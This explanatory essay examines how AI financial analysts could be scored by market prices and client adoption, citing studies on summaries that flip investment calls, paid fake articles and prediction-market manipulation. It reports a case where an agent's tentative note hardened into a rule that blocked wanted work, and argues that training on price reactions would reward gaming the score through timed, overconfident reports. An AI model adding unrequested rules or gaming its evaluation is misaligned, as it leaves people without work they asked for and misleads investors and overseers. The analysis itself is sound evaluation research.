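In September 2026 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT for banks and investment firms, which it designed with Morgan Stanley and the advisory firm Evercore. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Financial Services* (2026) says the product can turn financial data into valuation models, research notes and pitchbooks (presentations for prospective clients). Employees at the bank or investment firm review the drafts and decide what to do with them.

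OpenAI supports its claims of quality with benchmarks for finding information, financial reasoning and producing documents, but its announcement doesn't mention investment returns. Nick Turley, who heads ChatGPT, told reporters that a good demo can differ from usable output and that "you kind of rely on the experts" to get from one to the other (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI courts Wall Street with ChatGPT for financial services*). The product links figures and claims to the tables and passages they came from, which should help bankers find errors but doesn't guarantee better forecasts. Analysts who cited FactSet after it introduced Mercury used more sources, but their forecasts became less accurate.

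An AI laboratory would find it hard to collect market scores for such a product. The product supplies a draft, which the bank edits and may publish weeks later or not at all. By default, OpenAI doesn't train its models on customers' business data, so it normally couldn't match drafts to published reports.

Share prices have reacted to these products for reasons unrelated to the quality of any analysis. In May 2026 Anthropic released ten agent templates for financial work, such as building pitchbooks (Markets Media, *Anthropic Introduces Agents for Financial Services*, 2026). FactSet's shares fell by as much as 8.1 percent after the announcement (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Unveils AI Agents to Field Financial Services Tasks*, 2026). Investors had no reports from the new agents to judge, so they were presumably reacting to a perceived threat to FactSet's business.

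### A signed report with the wrong year

eFinancialCareers argues that a person will always have to sign research notes, because banks are liable for them, and that whoever signs will want to verify them first. A Chinese case suggests that the verification doesn't always happen.

In June 2026 the broker Founder Securities published a property report with two analysts' names on it. The report described measures that China's State Council had supposedly discussed at a meeting on 7 June 2026. Reporters from the newspaper Economic Information Daily checked the government's website and found the same passage in the record of a meeting on 7 June 2024. The State Council held no such meeting on 7 June 2026, which was a Sunday, and its meeting two days earlier was not about property.

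Nobody has established how the mistake happened. According to the newspaper, industry insiders generally suspect AI because a complete and accurate passage with the wrong date is a typical language model error. They think an analyst probably used an AI tool to collect material from the web and didn't check it.

The error could easily have had no visible effect on prices. Traders who follow Chinese property would have known there was no such meeting and ignored the claim. Anyone who believed it would probably have bought property shares in general, and an event study that subtracts the industry's return would remove most of that effect. The report also discussed sales of existing homes, and if it was right about those, it could have earned a good score despite the false date.

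Even errors that affect prices are hard to detect from price scores. Suppose an AI analyst invents a fact in one report out of twenty, and each invention lowers that report's price score by half a percentage point. Its average score falls by 0.025 percentage points. With the usual noise in a three-day window, it would take about 300,000 independent reports from each analyst to distinguish this one from an otherwise identical analyst that invents nothing. A person who carefully checked sixty of its reports would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one invention.

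### The Chinese industry's response

In October 2026 the Securities Association of China sent brokers a statistical report on the use of AI. According to Securities Times, the association found that most brokers had not defined where analysts may use AI and had no requirements for AI-supplied material. Some analysts had used false AI-generated content in public. The report bans the use of unverified data, opinions, market projections and conclusions from AI. It also recommends that brokers check AI output for truth, logic and compliance with the rules.

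The rules already required brokers to have a specialist review each report before publication, but Li Jianfeng points out that they contained nothing specific about AI. Li thinks false material often gets published because brokers mix public information, interview notes, outside databases and AI output without a common system for tracing where each item came from. If that is right, a second reviewer won't help much unless the broker also records the source of each item.

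A less demanding test is whether readers can tell AI research from human research, and the Founder report would have passed it. CFi.CN, a Chinese financial website, describes a system in which four AI agents collect news, prepare data, write a report and edit it. The researchers who presented the system used it to write a review of gold funds, and said that readers in a blind test could hardly tell the review from a person's work.

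A market score can't detect a failure that stops analysis from being produced, because there is no price response to measure. *What Broke When We Put AI Into Our Research Process* (Lozovoy, 2026), by an investment researcher, describes one such failure during a quarterly cycle of AI-assisted research on about twenty companies. An AI agent wrote two sentences as a provisional thought, and they ended up in the record of the project's rules. Later agents treated them as an approved rule, which eventually stopped a piece of work that Lozovoy wanted.

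### Summaries that change the investment call

The Founder passage contained a false statement that anyone could check, but a summary can also mislead when every statement in it is true. In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how often this happens, using 300 quarterly filings and 297 earnings calls from S&P 100 companies. From each filing, they used the section where managers discuss the results.

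GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, summarized each text in twenty bullet points, about 4 percent of its length. Two other small models, one from Google and one from Anthropic, then read either the full text or the summary. They estimated the probability that the text pointed to a return below −5 percent over the next quarter (bear), above 5 percent (bull) or in between (neutral). These categories correspond roughly to sell, buy and hold. The researchers averaged three readings of each text and counted a flip when the most likely category differed between the summary and the full text.

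A model can make different calls on the same text, so the researchers also had the models reread the full text to measure how often this happened.

| What the models read the second time | Calls that changed, filings | Calls that changed, earnings calls |
|---|---|---|
| The full text again | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| An ordinary summary | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| A summary written to preserve context | 21.2% | 22.1% |
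| The better supported of two such summaries | 19.5% | 19.9% |

*Flippin’ heck* (Klement, 2026) gives higher baselines of about 11 and 9 percent, but these are for Google's model alone. When that model was given ordinary summaries, its rating flipped for 33.0 percent of filings and 23.9 percent of earnings calls, so the gap from the baseline is still large. Klement also describes the flips as changes from buy to sell or sell to buy, which overstates the problem, because a change from neutral to bull also counts as a flip.

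The main cause seems to be that summaries keep headline results and drop qualifications. Facts that put a result in context made up 25 percent of the facts in the filings but only 9 percent in the summaries. When the researchers added the missing context back to summaries that had flipped a call, the original call returned in 37 percent of cases, compared with 16 to 19 percent when they added the same number of other facts.

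In one example, managers at the defence company Lockheed Martin said they couldn't yet quantify the opportunity from Golden Dome, a planned American missile defence system. They also couldn't rule out further problems with older programmes. One summary presented munitions and Golden Dome as the main new source of growth and left out the warning. Google's model made a neutral call from the full transcript and a bullish call from that summary.

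The best method in the table has two models each write a summary. An AI agent then checks the points where the summaries differ against the source and chooses one. About a fifth of the calls still changed with this method.

A flip isn't necessarily a mistake, since the call based on the full text may be the wrong one. The study used small, inexpensive models, and frontier models may preserve more of the context. The researchers didn't test whether human readers would also change their minds.

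They tested whether the problem shows up in prices by measuring the rank correlation between predicted and actual returns over the next quarter in a commercial forecasting product used by institutional investors. The method that chooses between two summaries scored 8.3 percent higher than the full text and 23.8 percent higher than ordinary summaries, so ordinary summaries scored about an eighth lower than the full text.

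Those are relative differences, and the paper doesn't report the correlations themselves. If the full text had a correlation of 0.05, ordinary summaries would have about 0.044 and the best method about 0.054. With a hundred companies over three quarters, each figure has a standard error of at least 0.058. The two methods would share much of that noise, but even if their errors had a correlation of 0.95, the gap of 0.010 would be only a little more than half its standard error. A price test of this size would probably miss a fault that changes nearly a third of the calls, although comparing the calls directly in 300 filings reveals it clearly.

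Prices are an even less reliable check on an AI analyst's work if traders use similar summaries and so make the same mistakes. Summaries from different models led to the same call about three-quarters of the time.

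## Adoption by professional investors as a score

Professional investors may notice mistakes that don't show up in share prices. A fund manager who buys shares because of a misleading summary can lose money, and someone who uses the same AI analyst every day has many chances to find its faults. Economists call the choice to keep using it a revealed preference, and they treat choices made with money at stake as better evidence of what people value than what people say. By this argument, the analysis that professionals keep using and paying for should be good.

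### From a free trial to a trade

A fund that accepts a free trial of an AI analyst shows little more than curiosity. If its staff still use the tool a year later, it probably saves them time, though their employer may have told them to use it. A fund that pays for the tool separately, out of its own profits, has decided that it is worth the price. A fund that buys $20 million of a company's stock on the tool's advice will lose $2 million if the stock falls by 10 percent.

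Trading on the advice is the hardest of these signals to fake, because pretending gets more expensive as the trade gets larger. It is also the hardest to observe, since outsiders rarely know why a fund bought a share. The best signal that a vendor or overseer can routinely see is probably that a client pays separately for the analysis and renews.

Renewals are much less noisy than prices. If 90 percent of clients renew with one AI analyst and 80 percent with another, about 200 clients of each are enough to detect the difference, provided the clients decide independently. In the earlier event-study example, comparing two analysts took about 19,000 reports from each.

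But the clients face the same noise when they judge the advice. Suppose a fund follows 50 recommendations in a year and holds each share for three months. With a daily standard deviation of 2 percent, each three-month return has a standard deviation of about 16 percent, and the average of 50 independent returns has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. If the recommendations add one percentage point each, their measured average contribution will still be negative about a third of the time. A client deciding whether to renew therefore has to rely mostly on other qualities, such as accurate facts and clear, prompt explanations, which an AI analyst can provide even if it forecasts badly.

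### What broker votes reward

Fund managers have graded human analysts for decades. In a broker vote, a fund's staff rate the brokers whose research helped them, and the fund uses the results to divide its trading commissions among those brokers. According to the research firm Greenwich Associates, most institutions also relied on the vote to choose which brokers to keep when they reduced the number they used.

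Clients can use votes to reward good analysis that produces no trade. Groysberg, Healy and Maber (2011), in *What Drives Sell-Side Analyst Compensation at High-Status Investment Banks?*, report that banks prefer votes to trading commissions as a measure of an analyst's work, partly because good research may persuade a client to keep a share. The client can then reward the bank with orders for other shares.

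Groysberg and colleagues studied pay records from a large investment bank for 1988 to 2005. Analysts named All-Stars in the magazine Institutional Investor's yearly poll of investors earned 61 percent more than comparable colleagues. The number of votes in the poll explained this premium, and these votes closely matched the votes clients used to divide commissions. But the researchers found no relationship between pay and the accuracy of earnings forecasts on any measure they used. The bank's research director had never tracked accuracy, and considered analysts good if clients paid for their services, whether or not their forecasts came true.

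Accuracy did affect who kept their jobs. Analysts who moved to a lower-status bank or disappeared from the forecast database had made larger errors than others covering the same companies. Banks seem to have removed very poor forecasters without ranking the rest by accuracy. If clients treat AI analysts similarly, adoption may show that an AI analyst isn't a very poor forecaster, but not which of two adequate ones is more accurate.

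Clients were probably paying for other things, such as meetings with analysts and industry knowledge. The bank's analysts held an average of 140 one-to-one meetings with clients in 2005. Brown, Call and colleagues (2013) surveyed 365 analysts for *Inside the “Black Box” of Sell-Side Financial Analysts* and found that industry knowledge ranked first among the factors that determined their pay.

Votes also change less from year to year than results do. An All-Star had about a 70 percent chance of keeping the title the following year, while an analyst on the Wall Street Journal's list of top stock-pickers had about a 20 percent chance of staying on it. Clients may recognise lasting skill that a single year's returns can't show, or they may vote out of habit.

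Investors' votes sometimes reward analysts for behaviour that harms other investors. Hirshleifer, Shi and Wu (2022), in *Do Sell-Side Analysts Say "Buy" While Whispering "Sell"?*, studied a Chinese competition in which fund managers vote for the best analysts. Managers were more likely to vote for analysts who had publicly recommended shares that the managers' own funds were selling. Such an analyst may be very useful to the manager, but members of the public who follow the recommendation are buying shares that the manager's fund is selling.

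Another problem with commissions is that they pay for several services at once. Di Maggio, Egan and Franzoni (2019), in *The Value of Intermediation in the Stock Market*, used more than 300 million trades to estimate what institutional investors value in a broker. On a $1 million trade, with a typical commission of about $1,300, investors would pay $100 to $200 for access to an analyst and another $200 to $400 for a top one. They would also pay $200 to $600 more for a broker with information about what well-informed investors were trading. About a third of investors placed no value on brokers' research. Clients were also slow to switch brokers, since a 1 percent increase in a broker's fees reduced its trading volume by only 0.47 percent.

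### When European funds had to pay separately

In January 2018 the European Union's MiFID II rules began requiring fund managers to pay for research separately from trading. Managers could use their own money or a research account funded by their clients. If the adoption argument is right, buyers who see a separate price should drop the worst research first.

Yifeng Guo and Lira Mota compared European companies with American ones from 2014 to 2018. The number of analysts per European company fell by 7.67 percent, and IR Impact's *How Mifid II has increased competition and improved research quality* reports that forecast errors fell by 18.02 percent relative to their earlier average. According to Columbia Business School's *Unbundling of Analyst Research* (2020), less accurate analysts tended to leave the market, and those who stayed became more accurate.

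*The Effects of MiFID II on Sell-Side Analysts, Buy-Side Analysts, and Firms* (Fang, Hope and colleagues, 2020) found a similar result using North American companies as the comparison. Coverage fell by 6.12 percent, and analysts who worked both before and after the change made more accurate forecasts. Prices also moved more after their recommendations, but this is weaker evidence of quality because each report stands out more when there are fewer.

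The studies disagree about which companies lost analysts. Guo and Mota found the decline mainly among large companies. Fang and colleagues found it was worse for small ones, and in their data the share of European companies with no analyst rose from 1 to 8 percent. Amzallag, Guagliano and Lo Passo, in *MiFID II Research Unbundling*, found no material evidence of harm to smaller companies. If Fang and colleagues are right, the average quality of research can improve when customers pay for it, while obscure companies get none.

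Britain's Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 40 investment firms between July 2018 and March 2019. Its *Implementing MiFID II* reports that the firms had cut their budgets for outside share research by 20 to 30 percent, yet most said they could still get the research they needed. Part of the saving came from lower prices, but firms had also become more selective. This suggests that before 2018 they took research they wouldn't have bought separately, so a broker's client list would have overstated how many clients valued its analysis.

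But separate payment didn't always lead to careful judgment. Some research providers told the FCA that clients paid from a fixed price list based on volume and did little to evaluate the content. An AI analyst could earn a great deal under that system just by producing more reports.

This signal may now weaken. The UK has allowed joint payments for research and trading again since August 2024, although investment firms there must have a method for identifying the research cost within the total, according to the law firm Ashurst. More flexible EU rules have applied since June 2026. An earlier, narrower exemption had not slowed the decline in investment research, according to a Council of the EU document. EU investment firms must still assess the quality of research every year using "robust quality criteria", according to McCann FitzGerald's *The Long and Winding Road (Back) to Bundling*. Those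 assessments could be more useful to an overseer than the payments, if firms were willing to share them.

### Hedge funds that trade as if they use ChatGPT

For AI, the most ambitious attempt to connect adoption with results is by Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Asset Management*. They couldn't see which hedge funds used AI, so they inferred it from the funds' quarterly reports of the shares they held. They gave ChatGPT transcripts of companies' earnings calls and asked 14 questions about each, such as whether the company expected its revenue to rise. Then they tested how much the answers helped explain each fund's trades, beyond what five ordinary financial variables explained:

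reliance = R² with ChatGPT's answers − R² without them

A statistical test based on this measure put hedge funds' adoption of generative AI at about 21 percent in 2022 and nearly 60 percent in 2024. The researchers also surveyed 33 of the funds, which reported similar adoption rates of 21 percent by the end of 2022 and 63 percent in 2024. The agreement is encouraging, but the survey was small, and its 2022 figure represents only seven funds.

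To estimate the effect on returns, they used a difference-in-differences design. Suppose funds with high and low reliance both earned abnormal returns of 0.2 percent a quarter before mid-2022, and afterwards earned 0.9 and 0.3 percent. The first group improved by 0.7 points and the second by 0.1, so the estimated effect is 0.6 points. The full version uses reliance as a continuous measure:

returnᵢₜ = β₁ × relianceᵢ,ₜ₋₁ × postₜ + β₂ × relianceᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + controls + quarter effect + error

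where postₜ is 1 from the third quarter of 2022 and 0 before. The coefficient β₁ measures how much more reliance was worth after the new models appeared. Across 644 hedge fund companies, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of reliance went with an extra 0.45 to 0.87 percentage points of abnormal return a quarter, or about 2 to 4 percent a year. Before mid-2022, reliance made no detectable difference.

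Other investment companies, such as mutual fund managers, did not clearly gain. Their raw returns fell as reliance rose, while one of the risk-adjusted measures improved slightly. Even among hedge funds, the gains went to large, older and more active companies.

The design has a selection problem because it removes any advantage that the reliant funds always had, but not one that began in 2022 for another reason. Among funds that had advertised AI jobs before ChatGPT's release, a one-standard-deviation rise in reliance was associated with an extra gain of 1.32 percent a quarter, compared with 0.25 percent for hedge funds as a whole. Sheng and colleagues think skilled staff use the tool better. But those staff may also have built other tools, or recognised earlier than most investors which companies would profit from the AI boom.

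Accidental fit can inflate the reliance measure, because adding 14 columns of random numbers would also raise R². For a fund with 60 trades in a quarter, these columns would on average explain about 26 percent of the variation that the five financial variables left unexplained. The average reliance in the sample is 0.26, so much of it could be accidental fit, which is largest for funds with few trades. The controls include a fund's size and turnover but not its number of trades. The researchers found similar results when they identified early adopters with a test that allows for accidental fit. However, that test used trades from the first half of 2022, some of which came before OpenAI released the underlying model in March, so it may have picked out funds that were already good at interpreting earnings calls.

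The paper also reports that trades in agreement with the AI's recommendations earned 2.57 percent a quarter, while other trades earned 0.35 percent. A trade could count as agreement even if it went against ChatGPT's opinion of the share, because the researchers fitted a separate equation to each fund. If a fund routinely sold shares that ChatGPT was optimistic about, it would count as relying on ChatGPT, and those sales would count as agreement.

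### Trading during ChatGPT outages

Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao avoided much of the selection problem by studying ChatGPT outages. An outage affects skilled and unskilled users alike, and is usually unrelated to the companies whose shares they trade. Marginal Revolution's *Trading with ChatGPT* quotes their finding that trading volume fell significantly during outages. The fall was larger for companies with news just before or during the outage, and for those whose institutional owners trade often.

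This is good evidence that some investors relied on ChatGPT when they traded, but volume would also have fallen if its advice had been bad. The researchers have some evidence on quality too. During outages, individual trades moved prices less and returns varied less, as one would expect if fewer well-informed people were trading. They also found that AI-assisted trading made prices more informative in the long run.

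Hedge funds may not account for much of this effect. Sheng and colleagues tested whether funds gained less from relying on AI in quarters with more outages. The gain was smaller in raw returns and after the simplest risk adjustment, but the difference was not statistically significant after the two more thorough adjustments. Only about 20 percent of the hedge funds in their survey said outages affected their work moderately or significantly.

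A vendor could run a cleaner version of this test by switching off its AI analyst for randomly chosen clients for a day, with their consent, and comparing their decisions with those of other clients. The result would depend on how hard the tool is to replace as well as how good it is. If clients can quickly switch to an equally good rival, losing even an excellent AI analyst could have little effect on their trading.

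### Using a tool without trusting it

Surveys show that people often keep using AI they don't fully trust. *Generative AI and Investor Processing of Financial Information* (Blankespoor, Croom and Grant, 2024) surveyed 2,175 private investors and found that 47 percent had used generative AI for investing. Among these users, 80 percent planned to continue, although 41 percent used it only rarely. Yet 54 percent of investors named reliability and accuracy as a concern. The main benefits they cited were speed (65 percent) and simplifying complex data (59 percent).

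These answers are consistent if people use AI for tasks where mistakes do little harm or are easy to spot. The most common uses were interpreting financial data and defining financial terms. Someone who asks what "free cash flow" means has good reason to return to a chatbot even if it can't predict share prices. An adoption score therefore needs to separate such questions from requests for a forecast or a rating. About half the respondents came from a brokerage app with its own AI assistant, so the survey probably overstates AI use among private investors in general.

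Professional analysts seem more reluctant. Xue and colleagues cite a survey by Christ and colleagues in which 58 percent of analysts were reluctant to use generative AI in their research and 55 percent worried about accuracy or bias. Only 9 percent said AI made their forecasts more accurate.

Hedge funds use AI for more consequential work. In the survey by Sheng and colleagues, 91 percent of the funds that used AI used it to process data and text, and 65 percent used it to improve investment decisions or strategies. More than half of the users said it had a moderate or significant influence on their decisions. But over 70 percent of funds found it at least moderately hard to fit the tools into their work, so a fund could abandon a good AI analyst because its software was hard to integrate.

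### When adoption rises and accuracy falls

Citations of FactSet roughly doubled after it launched Mercury, even though the forecasts in the reports citing it became less accurate. An overseer who scored Mercury by adoption would have rated it highly.

Some of the increase may have had nothing to do with Mercury, but the case shows how the adoption argument can fail. The argument depends on users losing out when their analysis is bad, and analysts at brokers lose little. At the bank that Groysberg and colleagues studied, somewhat less accurate forecasts wouldn't have reduced an analyst's pay. An analyst could therefore sensibly choose a tool that produces a richer report sooner, even if it makes the forecast slightly worse.

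Price probably mattered too. FactSet costs less than Bloomberg, and Mercury was free to existing subscribers. Analysts at smaller brokers increased their use of FactSet more than others did. When a vendor bundles a tool with data that clients already need, a renewed subscription doesn't show whether they value the tool.

Clients also copy each other. A fund manager may buy a well-known AI analyst because competitors have it, and because losses are easier to explain to the fund's investors when the tool is popular. Imitation makes a large number of users less informative, much as shared industry shocks do for a large number of reports. By the same formula, if clients' decisions have a correlation of 0.2, a thousand of them provide about as much evidence as five independent ones. The 200 clients that seemed enough to compare renewal rates would then be far too few, and adding more would barely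 help.

### Why a fund might hide a good AI analyst

An investor who finds a useful analysis usually profits more if nobody else has it. Suppose an AI analyst finds mispriced shares on which traders can make $10 million before prices correct. If only one fund traded on the analysis, it could earn most of that, but ten funds would average at most $1 million each. A fund that praised the AI analyst in public would risk losing profit to other funds that started using it.

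Sheng and colleagues found signs that this advantage shrinks as use spreads. In 2022, when about a fifth of hedge funds used AI, bid-ask spreads were wider for shares held heavily by funds that relied on AI, as one would expect if those funds were better informed. The effect was about seven times as large on days with earnings news. By 2024, when most hedge funds used AI, the effect on those days was no longer significant.

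The best users are hard to count because they are secretive. Only 33 of the 644 hedge fund companies in the main sample took part in the survey, and those with the most valuable methods had the least reason to. About 15 percent of surveyed funds had trained or adapted their own AI models, which don't appear in any vendor's sales figures. Fang and colleagues found that European investment firms hired more analysts after they had to pay separately for outside research, so some of the demand for good analysis may move inside firms, where outsiders can't observe it.

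The number of users can be a misleading score even when every user is skilled and honest. A vendor with an exceptionally good AI analyst might earn the most by selling it to a single fund at a high price, and a ranking by number of clients would then place it below a free chatbot.

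## How prices and adoption can be manipulated

An AI analyst can get a better score than it deserves by covering companies and dates for which high scores come easily, or by persuading readers of more than its evidence supports. Its owner or an ally can also trade to push the price in the direction the AI predicted. Such trading nearly always requires intent to mislead, but a developer who keeps whichever version scores best may select for easy targets and excessive persuasion without noticing.

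### Choosing easy targets

A three-day event window starts the day before a report appears. An AI analyst might publish one report in ten the day after a company announces earnings, with a rating that agrees with a 4 percent price move that has already happened. Those reports would add 0.4 percentage points to its average score, more than the 0.3 percent assumed earlier for the whole effect of a typical report. Training on such a score would teach a model to publish after big news and agree with the price move. Measuring returns from the minute a report is released removes most of this problem.

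Thinly traded shares are harder to deal with because the same amount of buying moves their prices much further. The study *The Ripple Effect* finds that fake news influences stock prices more strongly when the stocks are relatively illiquid and when markets are uncertain. Dividing each price response by the share's usual volatility only partly corrects for low liquidity, because the same order can move two equally volatile shares by different amounts.

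People who write fake financial articles seem to choose their targets in a similar way. They pick companies that give little guidance about the future and have complicated accounts, and they publish more in the days before quarterly earnings reports, when investors are paying attention (University of Colorado Boulder, 2025).

However, the easiest target depends on the score, since obscure companies suit someone who wants to move a price, but someone who wants readers is better off with well-known companies in trouble. *Strategic bot activity in financial social media* (2026) examines automated Twitter accounts between 2019 and 2022. The bots posted disproportionately about shares that were falling and under selling pressure, especially those that many analysts covered. Company size made little difference.

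### Persuading readers beyond the evidence

In the weight model, an analyst can increase the immediate price move by sounding more convincing (a higher k) or by claiming more (a higher s). Training an AI on the immediate price move would reinforce both, even if nobody wanted the AI to mislead.

The best evidence of how far manipulation can go comes from articles that companies secretly paid for. *Fake News* (Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner, 2019) studied 171 of them, written by 20 authors about 47 companies. An undercover whistleblower had exposed the articles, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had investigated. In the three days after publication, abnormal trading volume was more than 50 percent higher than for other articles on the same platform. Among the smallest companies, share prices rose by an average of 8 percent over six months, then lost the whole gain over a year.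 A score based on market reactions over either three days or six months would have rewarded these articles.

The 8 percent figure is uncertain. If the shares' daily returns had a standard deviation of 3 percent, the average six-month return would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points, even if all 47 companies were in the smallest group. Kogan and colleagues also examined a much larger set of articles that an algorithm flagged as probably deceptive. They found a similar but weaker pattern for the smallest companies and no price effect for large ones.

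One of the companies was Galena Biopharma, which paid for at least twelve promotional articles through public relations firms. Its share price rose from about $2 in the summer of 2013 to over $7 in January 2014. The company raised $32.6 million by selling new shares during the rise, and seven insiders then sold more than $16 million of their own. Other factors may have contributed, but a grader who looked only at the price would have rated the articles highly.

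The paid articles had a more authoritative tone and a clearer structure than ordinary ones, and readers' comments didn't help identify them. A language model can easily learn to produce this tone and structure without stating anything false.

*Fake News, Investor Attention, and Market Reaction*, another study of the SEC's crackdown, is more reassuring. It reports that fake articles attracted more attention than legitimate ones but led to a smaller rise in trading and a smaller price reaction. The researchers conclude that the market appears to price fake news correctly, although commenters couldn't detect it and editors had only modest success. This conflicts with the higher trading volume that Kogan and colleagues found. The results may differ because the two studies compared the fakes with different kinds of honest article, but that is a guess.

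The fraud also affected honest writers. The published version of *Social Media and Financial News Manipulation* (Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner, 2023) reports that private investors traded less on all news on these platforms after they learned of the fraud. For small companies, trading volume fell by 23.5 percent. An honest AI analyst's score on the same website would have fallen because of other authors' fraud.

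Some people pay analysts to draw attention to a stock rather than to make a particular claim about it. Economic Information Daily describes a Chinese case in which a broker's chief electronics analyst took 180,000 yuan (roughly $25,000) and a colleague took 50,000 yuan. In return, they used the chief analyst's position to produce a research report that would draw attention to Litong Electronics' shares. A court sentenced both to prison and fined them. A report can draw attention to a stock even if everything in it is accurate, so checking its facts might not reveal the payment. An AI analyst's owner could sell the same service by choosing which companies it covers.

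### Trading on an attack

An author who bets on a price fall can profit from an article even if the price recovers within a week. In *Short and Distort*, Mitts (2020) examined 1,720 pseudonymous articles attacking medium-sized and large companies, published on Seeking Alpha between 2010 and 2017. The shares had a cumulative abnormal return of −1.06 percent two days after publication and −0.73 percent by the fifth day, so about 31 percent of the fall had reversed. Attacks by authors who used their real names didn't show this pattern.

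Mitts also found unusual buying of put options, which gain value when a share falls, on the day before publication. The timing is suspicious because hardly anyone except the author would have known that an article was coming, but Mitts can't prove that the authors made these trades.

Many of the attacks may have been right, since the other 69 percent of the fall remained after five days and trading on the attacks was profitable on average. The short seller Carson Block goes further in *Distorting the Shorts* (2022), arguing that Mitts' own data show that investors largely perceived these articles as correct. Both men have an interest in the dispute, because Block's firm publishes attacks on companies and Mitts consults on legal cases about such campaigns.

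Readers are slow to stop trusting an author whose attacks cause price drops that keep reversing. Mitts explains this with a 1992 model by Roland Bénabou and Guy Laroque. Suppose readers think an author is equally likely to be honest or to say the opposite of what the evidence suggests. If honest authors were always right, a single wrong call would expose a liar. But if honest authors are right only 53 percent of the time, as in the earlier example of a three-day response to news, one wrong call lowers the probability that readers assign to the author being honest only from 50 to 47 percent.

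Detecting the reversal statistically is no quicker. With a daily standard deviation of 2 percent, it would take about 860 articles to detect an average reversal of 0.33 percentage points. Prices probably reverse by more than that after a habitual manipulator's articles, but an author who loses readers' trust can start again under a new name. Seeking Alpha makes this harder by requiring contributors to disclose their identity privately and banning multiple accounts, according to Hirshleifer and colleagues. An AI vendor gets much the same fresh start when it releases a new version, even if it doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

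### Do markets resist manipulation?

Manipulators may make prices more accurate. *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) models a market in which one trader wants to move the price to a level the other traders don't know. Well-informed traders can profit by betting against the manipulator, so more people find it worthwhile to become informed. The more uncertain the manipulator's target, the larger this benefit can be. Random trading has a similar effect in the Grossman and Stiglitz model.

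The Overcoming Bias blog post *Rah Price Manipulators* argues that other traders will change their behaviour once they expect manipulators, and that prices will be more accurate on average as a result. It accepts that a manipulator who buys will push the price up if everyone else's behaviour stays the same. The post cites supportive laboratory experiments but says that neither they nor the theory guarantees greater accuracy.

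Later experiments were less favourable. In *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021) gave eight traders clues that together revealed which of three possibilities was true. Four managers watched the prices and voted on a policy. In some rounds, two of the traders were manipulators, who would earn a large bonus if the managers chose a particular wrong policy. Prices identified the truth in over 90 percent of markets without manipulators. The share fell to 75 percent when everyone knew that manipulators were present, and to 68 percent when manipulators were present but the others knew only that there was an even chance of this.

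With manipulators present, the managers earned less on average than if they had ignored the market. When there were no manipulators but the managers couldn't be sure of that, they gave up 37 percent of what they could have gained from following prices. Choo and colleagues say that manipulators made prices completely uninformative in an earlier experiment, reported in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011).

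#### When manipulation pays

Pushing a price up or down without any information normally loses money. A manipulator who sells shares lowers the price they receive, and buying the shares back raises the price they pay. *Manipulation and the Allocational Role of Prices* (Goldstein and Guembel, 2008) shows that such manipulation can be profitable when someone bases a decision on the price.

Suppose a company worth $100 a share is considering a project that is equally likely to add $20 or lose $10 a share. The project is worth $5 on average, but the shares trade at $106 because informed traders might warn the company away from a bad project. A speculator who knows nothing about the project sells the shares short, then sells more to drive the price down. The managers take the lower price as bad news and cancel the project. The shares are now worth $100, so the speculator can buy them back at a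 profit.

A speculator can't profit the same way by buying. If uninformed buying persuades the managers to go ahead, the shares are worth $105 on average, so a speculator who paid $106 loses money. Goldstein and Guembel find that the selling strategy works when the project is only modestly attractive, its outcome is very uncertain, and managers expect to learn something from the market.

An overseer who withdraws AI analysts after bad price scores could be in the same position as those managers. A speculator might short the vendor's shares and then sell stocks the AI analyst had recommended, lowering its score and leading the overseer to withdraw a sound product. This would damage a good company and reward the speculator for distorting the signal, whereas in the earlier example of a regulator who watches prices, intervention made a bad company more valuable and blurred the signal.

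#### A test on 817 markets

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, measured how long a manipulated price stays wrong. They used Manifold, a website where people bet on future events with a currency that, at the time, they could convert into donations to charity. In each of 817 markets, they randomly chose to raise the price by five percentage points, lower it by five, or do nothing. They left out any market that would have cost more than about $2 to move.

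The bets created a 10-point gap between the markets whose prices they raised and those whose prices they lowered. The gap was still about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. In a follow-up on 110 real-money markets, other traders again corrected only part of the change.

Prices recovered faster in busier markets. After a week, 33 percent of the gap had closed in markets with an above-median number of traders, compared with 17 percent in the others. In markets whose question also appeared on the forecasting site Metaculus, 47 percent had closed, compared with 23 percent elsewhere. Neither difference is quite significant at the usual 5 percent level, but both are consistent with the researchers' model, in which prices recover less when traders treat the current price as evidence and don't recover at all when traders believe it completely.

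The Manifold markets had only 27 traders on average, so the results probably exaggerate how long a large company's share price would stay wrong. They are more relevant to shares that few people trade. In an earlier experiment at racetracks, the effect of random bets disappeared within about 20 minutes, though the researcher also cancelled the bets.

Hanson and Oprea could be right about accuracy even if market scores are easy to distort. After 60 days, each manipulated price on Manifold was off by about 2.8 percentage points. That adds less than 0.001 to a forecast's expected squared error, on a scale where always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. But a market score measures the change in a price over a short window, and a good report may move a share price by only 0.3 percent. A distortion that barely affects a forecast's accuracy can easily be several times larger than the price change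 being scored.

### When the readers are also models

Many investors now use a language model to interpret news before they trade. In *When Machines Disagree*, Cheng, Hu and Li (2026) used models from six providers to predict how headlines from 2023 and 2024 would affect share prices. Their predictions often differed. When the cinema company AMC sold its stake in a Saudi joint venture, four models rated the news as good for the next day's price and two rated it as bad. The researchers traced such differences to the causes and effects each model identified in the news, so the disagreement wasn't just random variation.

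When disagreement between providers was one standard deviation higher, returns over the following week, excluding the first day, were 0.12 percentage points lower. Cheng and colleagues suggest that optimists push the price too high when pessimists can't easily sell short. The link between disagreement and lower returns was 67 percent weaker during ChatGPT outages, which is evidence that investors' use of these tools contributes to it. Next-day abnormal trading volume was also 4.6 percent higher when models disagreed more, so an AI analyst scored on volume could benefit from writing ambiguously.

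Agreement between models may be a bigger problem for a market score than the disagreement the study examines. If the models readers use misread a filing in the same way as the AI analyst, the price response looks like independent confirmation of the mistake.

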